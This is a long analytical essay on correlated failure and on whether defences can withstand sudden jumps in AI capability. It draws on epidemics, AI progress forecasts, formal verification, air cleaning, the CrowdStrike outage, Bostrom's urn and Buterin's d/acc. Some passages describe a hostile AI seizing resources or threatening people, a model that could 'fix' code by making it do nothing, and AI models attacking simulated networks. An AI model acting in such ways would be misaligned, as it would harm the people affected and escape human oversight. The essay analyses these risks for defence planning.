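After 1492, ships brought smallpox, measles and other diseases from Europe and Africa to the Americas, where hundreds of societies, from small farming villages to the Inca empire, had never encountered them and had no immunity. People who survive smallpox are usually immune for life, so in Europe the disease mostly struck children. In the Americas it struck adults too, and the people who grew the food and nursed the sick fell ill at the same time. Smallpox reached the island of Hispaniola by the end of 1518 and Mexico in 1520, where it killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac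 during the war with the Spanish.

Scholars disagree widely about how many people died, mainly because nobody knows how many lived there before Europeans arrived. Estimates for the whole of the Americas in 1492 range from about 8 million to more than 100 million. For central Mexico in 1519, they range from about 5 million to 25 million. The population there had fallen to roughly 1 million by the early 1600s, a loss of between 80% and 96%, and few dispute that this was catastrophic.

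The larger dispute is about how much of the loss was due to a lack of immunity. On Hispaniola, Spanish counts of the native population fell from about 60,000 in 1508 to about 26,000 in 1514, before the first recorded smallpox epidemic. Other diseases may have arrived earlier, but forced labour, hunger and violence clearly killed many people. The historian David Jones has argued that accounts based on immunity alone make the deaths look inevitable and leave out what the colonisers did.

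On the Faroe Islands in 1846, about 6,000 of nearly 8,000 people caught measles within months because hardly anyone under 65 had been exposed to it before, but fewer than 200 died. In Fiji in 1875, where the population also had no immunity, measles killed about a fifth of the people or more. The lack of immunity explains why so many people fell ill at once, but the number who died also depended on food, nursing and whether society kept working. The illness was therefore a common cause failure, while many of the deaths were part of a cascade.

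War had a similar double role. The Spanish took the Aztec capital in 1521 with tens of thousands of native allies, whose help made the conquest possible. Smallpox weakened these allies as well as the Aztecs. The conquest also spread disease and destroyed the means of coping with it.

The failures were not simultaneous, and some peoples avoided smallpox for centuries because they lived far from the coast. The delay did little to protect them because they had no way to use the extra time. In 1832 the US government began vaccinating some Native American peoples, but it did not extend the programme to the Mandan on the upper Missouri. Smallpox killed about nine in ten of them in 1837, when a vaccine had existed for about forty years. The cost argument fails in cases like this, because other people controlled the vaccine and the Mandan could not buy it.

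These histories are a small and unrepresentative sample, since people remember collapses better than failed attacks. They do show that a collapse can be widespread without affecting everyone equally. They also suggest that recovery depends on whether defenders can fix the weakness they share. Italians could do this by rebuilding their walls, but there was no way to give a whole continent immunity in time.

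### The argument about abrupt progress in AI

Researchers who worry about AI have long disagreed about whether to expect jumps. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that progress would be fairly continuous. He reasoned that because many people compete to build useful AI, someone will build a slightly worse system before anyone builds an extremely capable one, and the worse system will already have affected the world. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

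Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field, expected a much more abrupt change. He thought an AI able to improve itself might cross a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies away while each split atom causes slightly less than one more to split, and grows exponentially once that number passes one. He also pointed to human evolution, in which brains a few times larger than a chimpanzee's led to spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for engineering ability, whereas companies are trying to produce capable AI and will therefore find the smaller gains first.

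Their disagreement was partly about whether anyone was trying to improve the ability. Grace's results give Christiano some support, because sudden advances were more common in features of products, such as the size of ships, than in measures of overall performance. This is less reassuring for defenders, because Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and competition does less to make progress gradual when an ability is a by-product of general progress.

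*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes discontinuous progress from continuous but very fast progress, and events since 2025 have shown mainly that progress is fast. In 2021 Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's forecast, but it doesn't show whether progress was discontinuous.

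Measurements from early 2026 are hard to interpret for a similar reason. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures them by the length of task, in hours of expert work, that they can complete about half the time. In January, when the best model managed about 5 hours on software tasks, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that this length would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The model's successor, released two and a half months after that model, managed about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the plausible range for the successor was 5 to 66 hours, which would fit either no improvement or a huge jump.

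### The pace inside Anthropic

Better evidence came in November 2026, after METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, was rising 1.9 times as fast. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

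Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

Readers of METR's chart disagree about whether it shows a jump or a steeper slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks the unreleased models on the chart rule this out because they show that progress has continued at the faster rate. A pseudonymous commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. The chart has too few models, with margins of error too wide, to settle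 which reading is right.

The chart also gives a hint of how far internal models are ahead. By dprkay's estimate, two of them were about three weeks of progress ahead of public models with the same dates. That probably understates the gap, because the models compared seem to be different versions of the same underlying models. The two-month wait for a public model of Mythos Preview's class suggests a longer lead.

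If AI keeps accelerating research, Yudkowsky's chain reaction becomes more plausible. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' work must speed up for overall AI progress to double its pace. Models improve through more computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Testing new methods also takes computing power, so on a simple model, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Discoveries also become harder as the easy ones run out, so Cotra's rough guess for the speed-up needed today is about ten times. Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence, and a different model of research would give a different number.

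*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities of public models were becoming harder to measure, which makes any jump harder to recognise.

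### Why steady progress can arrive as a jump

Defenders may face a jump even if Christiano is right that progress at the frontier is gradual. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903 and became faster than ocean liners fairly early, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping. When their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, the record for crossing the ocean jumped to about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so shipping companies faced the result of sixteen years of progress all at once.

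Attacks with many stages have thresholds too. Suppose a break-in takes 32 steps, as in the UK and US institutes' simulated company network, and the attacker must succeed at all of them in one attempt. An AI model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 3% of attempts. At 95% it completes 19%, and at 99% it completes 72%, more than twenty times the rate at 90%.

Release schedules also create jumps in capability. A company may improve its models every week but release one every six months, so defenders and attackers outside the company receive six months of progress at once. If progress becomes twice as fast and the schedule stays the same, each release brings what used to be a year of progress. The same kind of jump occurs when someone steals an unreleased model or publishes the parameters of a strong one.

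Defenders can also create jumps by upgrading rarely, even when attackers improve smoothly. Suppose each defender renews its protection every six years, and each renewal restores the narrow group's original advantage, an average of three standard deviations over current attackers. If attackers gain half a standard deviation a year and the renewals are evenly staggered, about 13% of defenders are vulnerable at any time. If attackers gain a full standard deviation a year, the share is 50%. If all the defenders renew in the same year, nearly all are safe just after the renewal and, at the faster pace, 99.9% are vulnerable just before the next one.

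Some of these jumps are predictable. Grace notes that anyone who had compared the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes in the 1950s could have forecast that intercontinental missiles would be a huge leap, because rockets were improving faster and could not cross an ocean until they were very fast. In the 32-step example, a regulator would need to track the model's reliability at each step to forecast the rise in successful break-ins, because the number of break-ins would stay near zero until late.

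## Which defences hold even against a much stronger attacker?

Defenders don't have to forecast a jump in attackers' abilities if their protection doesn't depend on how skilled attackers are. A filter that traps particles by size works as well on a virus from an expert laboratory as on a natural one. Training staff to recognise forged emails, however, works only while forgers make noticeable mistakes.

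In the threshold model, a defence like the filter is stronger than any attacker anyone expects. It can still fail if one of its assumptions is false, such as that people breathe the air that has passed through it. But the chance of that rises slowly or not at all as attackers improve. Suppose each of the hundred hospitals in the narrow group had such a defence against every kind of attack, with a 1% chance each year that one of its assumptions failed, independently of the other hospitals. About one hospital a year would fail, and a jump of 6, which defeats 99.9% of the group with its current defences, would make no difference.

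No real defence covers every kind of attack, but several almost fully cover one kind. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) grades possible AI progress in five steps, and the last two are AI at "hard limits" and AI that breaks them. The defences below mostly rely on limits in mathematics or physics, so they should last longer than those that rely on attackers' lack of skill.

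### Machine-checked software

A proof can cover every possible input to a program, whereas a test covers only the inputs someone tried. To prove a program correct, someone writes a specification, which states exactly what the program must do or must never do, and a chain of reasoning from the code to that specification. A small separate program, the proof checker, verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) pointed out in *Prediction* that AI suits this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. If a correct proof establishes that a program never writes outside its own memory, even a much stronger attacker can't make it do so.

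The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. According to seL4's developers, the proofs of its correctness rule out whole classes of common error, including buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. Building the kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C code, took roughly two person-years, and proving it correct took about twenty, which is more expert labour than most other projects could provide.

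AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the work took a few weeks, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says it produced about 180 million lines of proof.

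The method in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the small test programs that developers of open-source libraries already write to check whether random data crashes a library. The team compiled each test program with extra checks that turn a hidden memory error into a crash. Software then converted the test into a theorem stating that the program ends normally for every input smaller than 64 MB, and Claude had to prove it. When a bug made the theorem false, Claude repaired the library and proved the repaired version. The team penalised repairs and audited them all, because a model could otherwise "fix" a program by making it do nothing. The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some triggered only by inputs of tens of megabytes.

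The weak point of a proof is its specification. Lim and colleagues describe a library for reading data in pieces, whose test program opens the data, reads once and closes it. This test program can be proved never to crash. But the library miscalculates how much data is left after the first read, so any ordinary program that reads twice may run past the end. The proof is correct but covers only one way of using the library. Lim and colleagues want to prove theorems about every legitimate sequence of calls, and have written suitable test programs for 29 libraries. Those theorems are harder to prove because the sequences can be of any length.

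Older verified systems had similar gaps. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of IronFleet, a verified system for coordinating several computers. IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once, and when researchers disabled the code that prevented repeats, the system still passed verification. *DafnyCert* also reports that, in a benchmark of small verified programs, about 70% of the single-method specifications labelled as strong allowed more than one answer to the same question. One program calculates how many rungs a ladder needs, but its specification required only that the number not be negative. A program that always answered zero met this specification, although the right answer for one ladder was 462.

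AI can write inadequate specifications as quickly as it writes proofs. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents wrote both the specification and the program. Between 11% and 15% of the programs that passed verification still failed hidden tests. Human experts can also get specifications wrong, as *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found in software that Amazon's cloud business had already verified.

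Assumptions about the machine are the other weak point, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for one type of chip and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, and that any device that can write to memory directly can be trusted. They also assume that the hardware works as its makers describe, and they don't cover secrets that leak through how long an operation takes. Attackers can sometimes make hardware misbehave. Researchers have shown since 2014 that, on some memory chips, a hostile program can alter data it has no permission to touch by disturbing the chip's electrical charges.

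An attacker's skill therefore helps only in finding a false assumption, which is a much smaller search. The record so far is encouraging. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviewed the bugs in CompCert, a verified program that translates source code into machine instructions, and found none in the verified parts. Most were in the unverified last stage, which prints the instructions.

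Coverage is growing quickly but remains narrow. The October proofs apply to RISC-V, a chip design that few office computers use. Eight days later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, described a comparable proof for x86, the design most office computers use. In November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, reported proofs of the core protections in the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions. Those proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the app's whole encryption library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

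Proving that software never crashes also leaves some disasters possible. The Log4j flaw came from a feature that its developers had added on purpose, so such a proof would not have removed it. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead state which properties they have proved and what they took on trust. Most of the remaining work is in that step. According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), people can leave the proofs to AI agents but must review the specification carefully themselves.

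### Combining two encryption methods

Mathematicians can't yet prove that public-key encryption is hard to break, so cryptographers combine two methods. A browser and a website agree on two secret keys, for example one using elliptic curves and one using ML-KEM, the lattice-based standard, and mix them into the key that encrypts the conversation. An attacker who works out only one of the secrets still can't calculate that key. In the threshold model, the combination is as strong as its stronger part.

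Combining two methods relies on them not failing together. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being broken within a decade. If those chances are independent, the chance that both are broken is 1%. If half of each method's risk comes from a shared cause, such as an AI that is good at all the relevant mathematics, the beta-factor formula gives about 5%, so adding the second method only halves the risk.

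If the reported weaknesses in elliptic curves are real, traffic encrypted with both elliptic curves and lattices is still safe, but now depends on lattices alone. A conversation that must stay secret for decades would need a third method, or a replacement for elliptic curves, to be protected by two methods again.

Combining classical and post-quantum key agreement adds only about a kilobyte in each direction. Combining digital signatures adds more, because the smallest ML-DSA signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve one. Governments have disagreed about whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. The French and German security agencies have recommended combining the two types of algorithm, while the NSA has considered ML-KEM sufficient by itself.

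Two unrelated encryption methods can still fail together if they rely on the same component, such as a random number generator. Between 2006 and 2008, a faulty change to the Debian version of Linux left its random number generator with so few possible starting points that attackers could guess the resulting keys. Any second method using the same generator would have failed too. Combining encryption methods also doesn't protect a hospital whose staff give a password to an impostor, because the attacker can then read the messages after the computer has decrypted them.

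### Disconnection and manual operation

Attackers can't send commands over the internet to a machine that isn't connected to it, even with a much better hacking model. This defence can fail if someone carries an attack in. Around 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet worm reached the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on USB drives, although those systems were not on the internet. It is thought to have ruined about a thousand centrifuges. Attackers who became much better at deceiving people could persuade more staff to plug in an infected device, so disconnection resists a jump in software skill better than a jump in deception.

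Disconnection is inconvenient every day, and Lohn lists the frustration of working in disconnected buildings among the drawbacks of a world that favours attackers. A hospital can't disconnect everything, because laboratories have to send results and ambulances have to send warnings. But it can disconnect the controls for its oxygen supply, generators and drug pumps, which rarely need to receive anything from outside.

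Systems that have to stay connected can get equivalent protection if people are able to run them by hand. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies, switched off about 30 substations and left some 225,000 customers without power. The companies sent crews to work the switches by hand and restored the supply within about six hours. Manual operation works whatever the cause of the failure, so the crews would have been just as useful if the attackers had broken an encryption method or if a software update had gone wrong.

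Manual operation requires equipment that still has switches and staff who remember how to use them. After an attack in October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center lost its electronic records for about a month, and some of its younger doctors had never worked with paper ones. The attack cost the hospital more than $50 million. Working by hand is also slower, but without paper a country's hospitals could be left treating almost no patients on their worst day. If paper lets each hospital treat 60% of its usual patients, the country can treat roughly 60% on that day, however strong the attacker is.

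### Filtering and irradiating air

Unlike vaccines and antibodies, air filters and ultraviolet light don't have to recognise a pathogen to work against it. A filter removes airborne particles whether they contain measles virus, a designed virus or only dust. The high-efficiency filters many hospitals use catch at least 99.97% of particles 0.3 micrometres across, which is about the hardest size to catch. Ultraviolet light damages DNA and RNA, and every known pathogen needs one or the other to reproduce, except for the rare infectious proteins called prions.

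Epidemiologists estimate the effect with the Wells–Riley equation. The chance that someone in a room becomes infected is

P = 1 − e^(−Iqpt/Q)

where I is the number of infectious people present, q is the rate at which each gives off infectious doses, p is the rate at which the person breathes, t is the time spent there and Q is the flow of clean air. Increasing the clean air fivefold cuts the dose to a fifth, regardless of the pathogen. If the risk of infection was 18%, it falls to 4%.

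But a more infectious pathogen has a higher q, so a fifth of the dose may still be large. If people in the room would inhale five infectious doses on average, their risk of infection is over 99%, and fivefold cleaner air lowers it only to 63%. Air cleaning therefore reduces the dose by a fixed factor but does not block an attack completely. An attacker could also choose a hardier organism, since some bacterial spores survive much more ultraviolet light than most viruses.

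Air cleaning also has to reach the places where people infect one another. Suppose each sick person infects three others, and cleaning a room cuts infections there to a fifth. The outbreak shrinks only if more than five sixths of infections would otherwise happen in the cleaned rooms. If only half would, each case still leads to 1.8 more.

Experiments in schools suggest that coverage matters in practice. In the 1930s and 1940s, the engineer William Wells and colleagues put ultraviolet lamps in classrooms in and near Philadelphia. In a 1941 measles epidemic, about 13% of the children without immunity caught the disease in classes with lamps, compared with about 54% in classes without them. Later trials in New York State and England found much weaker effects, partly because children also caught infections elsewhere, such as on school buses. The large fall in transmission in *d/acc*'s imagined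 pandemic of 2042 likewise depends on filters being almost everywhere.

Filters and lamps would probably also work on mirror bacteria, because particle size doesn't depend on molecular handedness and ultraviolet light should damage mirror-image DNA as it does ordinary DNA. Filters and lamps would protect people indoors but not wild animals, crops or soil. They require fans, electricity and regular new filters, and they add noise. A newer kind of lamp can clean the air while people are in the room, because its shorter wavelength hardly penetrates living skin. In a test chamber in 2022, five such lamps cut airborne bacteria by 98%. The lamps also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms that use them still need ventilation.

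### When everyone adopts the same excellent defence

The hundred hospitals with a 1% annual risk did well in the earlier calculation because their assumptions failed independently. If they all buy the same product, and the 1% is the chance that this product fails, they will all fail together about once a century. That is close to the rate for the narrow group without the product, which failed completely about once in 115 years, and the average hospital's risk is also nearly the same. A fault in the product has replaced a jump in attackers' ability as the common cause of failure.

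On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches computers for signs of attack. Because Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows, the fault crashed whole machines, many of which crashed again at each restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines one at a time, often in person.

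Those 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the damage was out of proportion because large organisations favoured the product. A regulator counting computers would have missed how much depended on this one supplier. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found signs of disruption that day at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose networks they could observe.

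No attacker was involved. The update needed 21 pieces of information but the program supplied only 20, so Falcon read past the end of the list. Proofs like those of October 2026 exclude this kind of error in the code they cover, but they would not protect customers from a supplier whose update system attackers had taken over. In 2020, about 18,000 customers of the software company SolarWinds installed an update that spies had tampered with, and nobody noticed for months.

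Releasing updates in stages reduces the danger from a faulty update. CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its program, but sent the type of update that crashed their machines to everyone at once. It has since begun to release that type in stages. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 machines and probably seen the problem in time to stop. Waiting is risky when an attack is under way. If attackers take a day on average to reach each unprotected machine, a machine that waits four hours for an update has a 15% chance of being hit before it arrives. If attackers take 140 days, the chance is about 0.1%. A supplier could therefore use short stages for urgent updates and long ones for the rest. Stages do little against a tampered update like SolarWinds', because it appears to work normally.

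A second supplier helps against both. If half the hospitals used a different product with an independent 1% annual risk, all hundred would fail together about once in 10,000 years. But one half or the other would fail about once in 50 years, so each half must be able to cope without the other. In the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage, Macs, Linux machines and Windows computers with other security products kept running. A large hospital could use two products on each ward, so that every ward keeps some working computers if one product fails, though its technicians would have to maintain both.

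### Testing for joint failure

Regulators already test defenders, but mostly one at a time. EU rules, for example, require major financial firms to undergo a realistic simulated attack at least every three years. Separate tests, run by different teams years apart, reveal little about whether the firms would fail together.

A government could instead borrow a new AI model before its release and run it against many different defenders in the same week. The UK and US institutes did something close to this with Kimi K3 in July 2026, but they used simulated networks rather than copies of different real ones. An institute could, for example, build copies of forty hospitals' systems and give the previous model and the new one the same time and budget to attack each copy.

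If the old AI model breaks into two of the forty hospitals and the new one into five, the threshold model implies the jump was about half a standard deviation of the hospitals' defence strength. If the new one breaks into thirty, the jump was about 2.3 standard deviations, and the hospitals need a long head start before anyone can buy the new model. Benchmarks of AI models can't measure the jump relative to the hospitals' defences.

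The institute should then try each successful method, unchanged, on the other systems. If breaking into 30 hospitals took 30 separate methods, an attacker would have to do the work 30 times, even if each attempt took little effort. If one method works on 24 of them, those 24 share a weakness that should be repaired first. The fraction of systems that a single method breaks is also an estimate of g, the quantity that limits how much damage one new ability can do.

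Even if none of the forty hospitals in such a test were breached, the true share of vulnerable hospitals could be as high as about 7%, and hospitals that volunteer are probably better defended than those that don't. The test would also miss weaknesses that only a more capable model could exploit. Because the results would show attackers which hospitals are vulnerable, the institute should tell each hospital its own result and publish only the totals.

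For those weaknesses, defenders can practise the failure without simulating the attack. A health authority could ask ten neighbouring hospitals to do without the same supplier on the same morning, with staff ready to reconnect it if patients were at risk. The authority might learn how many of the ten had planned to send their patients to one another.

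## Does the risk of a sudden jump defeat the case for decentralised defence?

The argument that a sudden jump defeats decentralised defence has four premises.

1. A jump in attackers' capability that exceeds the spread of defences is likely enough to plan for.
2. An attacker will obtain the new ability before most defenders do.
3. The attacker will use it widely before those defenders adjust.
4. Central control would have prevented this.

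If all four premises hold, one authority should decide who may build or use such capabilities. Because the argument needs every premise, their probabilities multiply. Suppose a large enough jump has a 1% chance of occurring each year, as in the earlier worked example, and each of the other three premises then has an even chance of holding. Central control would prevent a disaster about once in 800 years. If each of the three had a 90% chance, it would do so about once in 137 years. Someone can therefore find every premise plausible and still expect central control to prevent a disaster only rarely. But preventing a bad enough disaster would be worthwhile even once in 800 years, so the answer also depends on the drawbacks of central control.

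### Bostrom's urn

Large jumps have been rare, and most did not threaten anyone's defences. The best-known reason to worry anyway comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and nobody can un-invent a technology.

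Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had instead discovered in 1933 that a piece of glass, some metal and a battery were enough to make one. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. Persuading other physicists to stop publishing would have meant telling them why, and someone else would have made the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments confiscate glass and batteries after several cities are destroyed, and people abandon the remaining cities.

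Decentralised defence can't protect cities from nuclear explosions, because no city can withstand one, however much cities differ in other ways. Bostrom's more general "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the present one, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and the world has no dependable way to solve its hardest problems of cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

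A technology's danger depends on both its power and its ease of use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, it would take hundreds of successful attacks to destroy civilisation, and most cities would probably survive. If the same team needed a year to make a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

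Reducing the number of would-be attackers helps less than it seems. Nobody knows whether destroying civilisation with some future technology would take one willing person, a thousand or a million. Halving the number of willing people prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one, a range of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, halving removes 5% to 10% of the risk, which matches Bostrom's estimate. A defence that doubles the number of successful attacks needed also removes only 5% to 10% of the risk, so defences against such a technology have to improve enormously to matter much.

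Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis also doesn't specify when the black ball would be drawn, which policymakers need some idea of. It might be a century away, and central control would have drawbacks every year until then. Progress in AI could bring it closer. In June 2026, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control over AI.

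Another reply is that the hypothesis may be true of some fields and false of others. Organisms that spread by themselves come closest to Bostrom's pathogen, and mirror bacteria are the nearest real candidate. Software is a weaker candidate, because a hospital can run on paper for a month and a machine-checked proof stays valid however skilled attackers become. So someone could accept strict control of a few biological techniques and still reject it for computing.

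### Buterin's answer

Bostrom favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. The d/acc programme has the same aim but also requires that the protective technologies not concentrate power. *d/acc* compares the kind of defence Buterin wants to democratic Switzerland and to Zomia, a highland region of South-East Asia whose people long lived mostly outside any state. It contrasts both with the lords and castles of the Middle Ages, since a castle protects people only while they obey its owner.

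Bostrom thinks protective technology offers no lasting solution where it is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where destruction keeps its advantage however far technology advances. Buterin expects defence to win in more fields than Bostrom does. Defences that hold against much stronger attackers, such as clean air and verified software, support Buterin's view, but they cover only some kinds of attack.

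Buterin accepts that if AI much more capable than people could arrive within a few years, the world would have to slow the dangerous work as well as speed up defence. His milder proposal is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over in the course of causing a catastrophe. This would give the organisations that repair slowly a reason to hurry. His stronger proposal is a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a permission each week. A single permission would cover every chip, so the bodies could not exempt a favoured company or country.

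The soft pause would also create a shared dependency. A fault in the permission system could stop every large AI chip at once, and attackers who could forge the signatures could keep the chips running. The weaknesses that AI found in cryptography in 2026 make forgery a practical concern. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes a reader who called the plan naive without military enforcement. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult.

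In a later reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone around 2030, Buterin argued that the scenario lets attack improve at an extraordinary pace while defence hardly changes. If the strongest AI could turn the world's fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, he argued, the second strongest could fit its buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. This is a good objection to any forecast that speeds up only one side, but it holds only if the second-strongest AI is close behind and its owners start the work before anyone attacks.

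The Effective Altruism Forum essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* objects that, according to research on war, defensive weapons such as anti-ballistic missiles can make war more likely, because a country that expects to survive retaliation has less reason not to attack. It argues that peace comes more from diplomacy than from inventions, but makes a partial exception for AI and especially for biotechnology. Its examples concern rival states, so the objection may not apply to defences that threaten nobody, such as a filter in a school.

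### Whether defenders can copy the attacker

An attacker's head start over most defenders matters less if the defenders can quickly do the same thing. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers a world in which a hostile AI controls 1% of all resources and people control the other 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could use whatever method the AI used to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so people would keep about 99% of the total. This argument assumes that people have an equivalent of any method the AI could use. The influence must also be flexible, like money or computing power, so that people can use it for whatever they later decide they want.

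Defenders who hold most of the world's resources and have access to the same tools as an attacker should keep their majority after a jump, provided they copy the new method quickly. Suppose an attacker with 1% of the world's resources finds a method that doubles its holdings every month, while everyone else's stay the same. If the rest copy the method after three months, the attacker's share stops growing at about 7%. If they take six months, it reaches 39%, and after seven months it reaches 56%, by which time they have lost their majority and copying won't restore it.

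Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail. People may not know how to build AI systems that reliably do what they want, while a hostile AI has no such difficulty in serving its own aims. People are also more fragile than machines, so an AI could threaten to kill them and they could not make an equivalent threat. Many people care less about the distant future than a hostile AI might, and so would invest less in shaping the future. In the comments on the essay, Christiano adds that some people may hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. Wei Dai points out there that people can't copy a strategy too complex for them to understand. Christiano expects them to rely on AI assistants for this, which again requires AI systems that reliably do what people want.

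Copying also works only against an opponent who wants to win something. If one group can release a deadly pathogen, giving 99 others the same ability protects nobody. The assumption therefore addresses the fear that one company or AI will take over, but not Bostrom's fear of the few people who want destruction for its own sake.

Advocates of decentralisation add that, with many developers competing, no one is likely to have sole access to a jump in capability for long. Events in 2026 support this view. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, and open-weight models were six or seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In the doubling example, that lead would be just about enough for an attacker to gain a majority, but real resources seldom double every month.

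The usual reply is that more developers mean more chances of misuse. If each developer has a 2% chance a year of releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards or letting someone steal it, the chance that at least one of ten independent developers does so is 18% a year. Competition may also raise each developer's own risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom.

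Both claims can be true, because having more developers makes a monopoly less likely but misuse more likely. The choice is like that between a single good program and four mixed ones, where variety made it more likely that at least one would fail but much less likely that all would fail at once. Having many developers is better where the world can recover from one misuse, as it can from most hacking, but having fewer would be safer for a pathogen that needs only one release.

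### When attack and defence both improve

The prediction that attackers will use the ability before defenders adjust is partly about speed. It also depends on what happens when both sides improve together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this with a model of software flaws. A system contains N flaws. Attackers look for them with effort A and defenders with effort D, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. Defenders repair every flaw they find, so an attacker's expected number of zero-days is

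min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the chance that defenders have missed any one of them. The table gives the results for a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws attackers find | Flaws defenders find | Zero-days left to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 10 | 45 |
| 10 | 50 | 5 |

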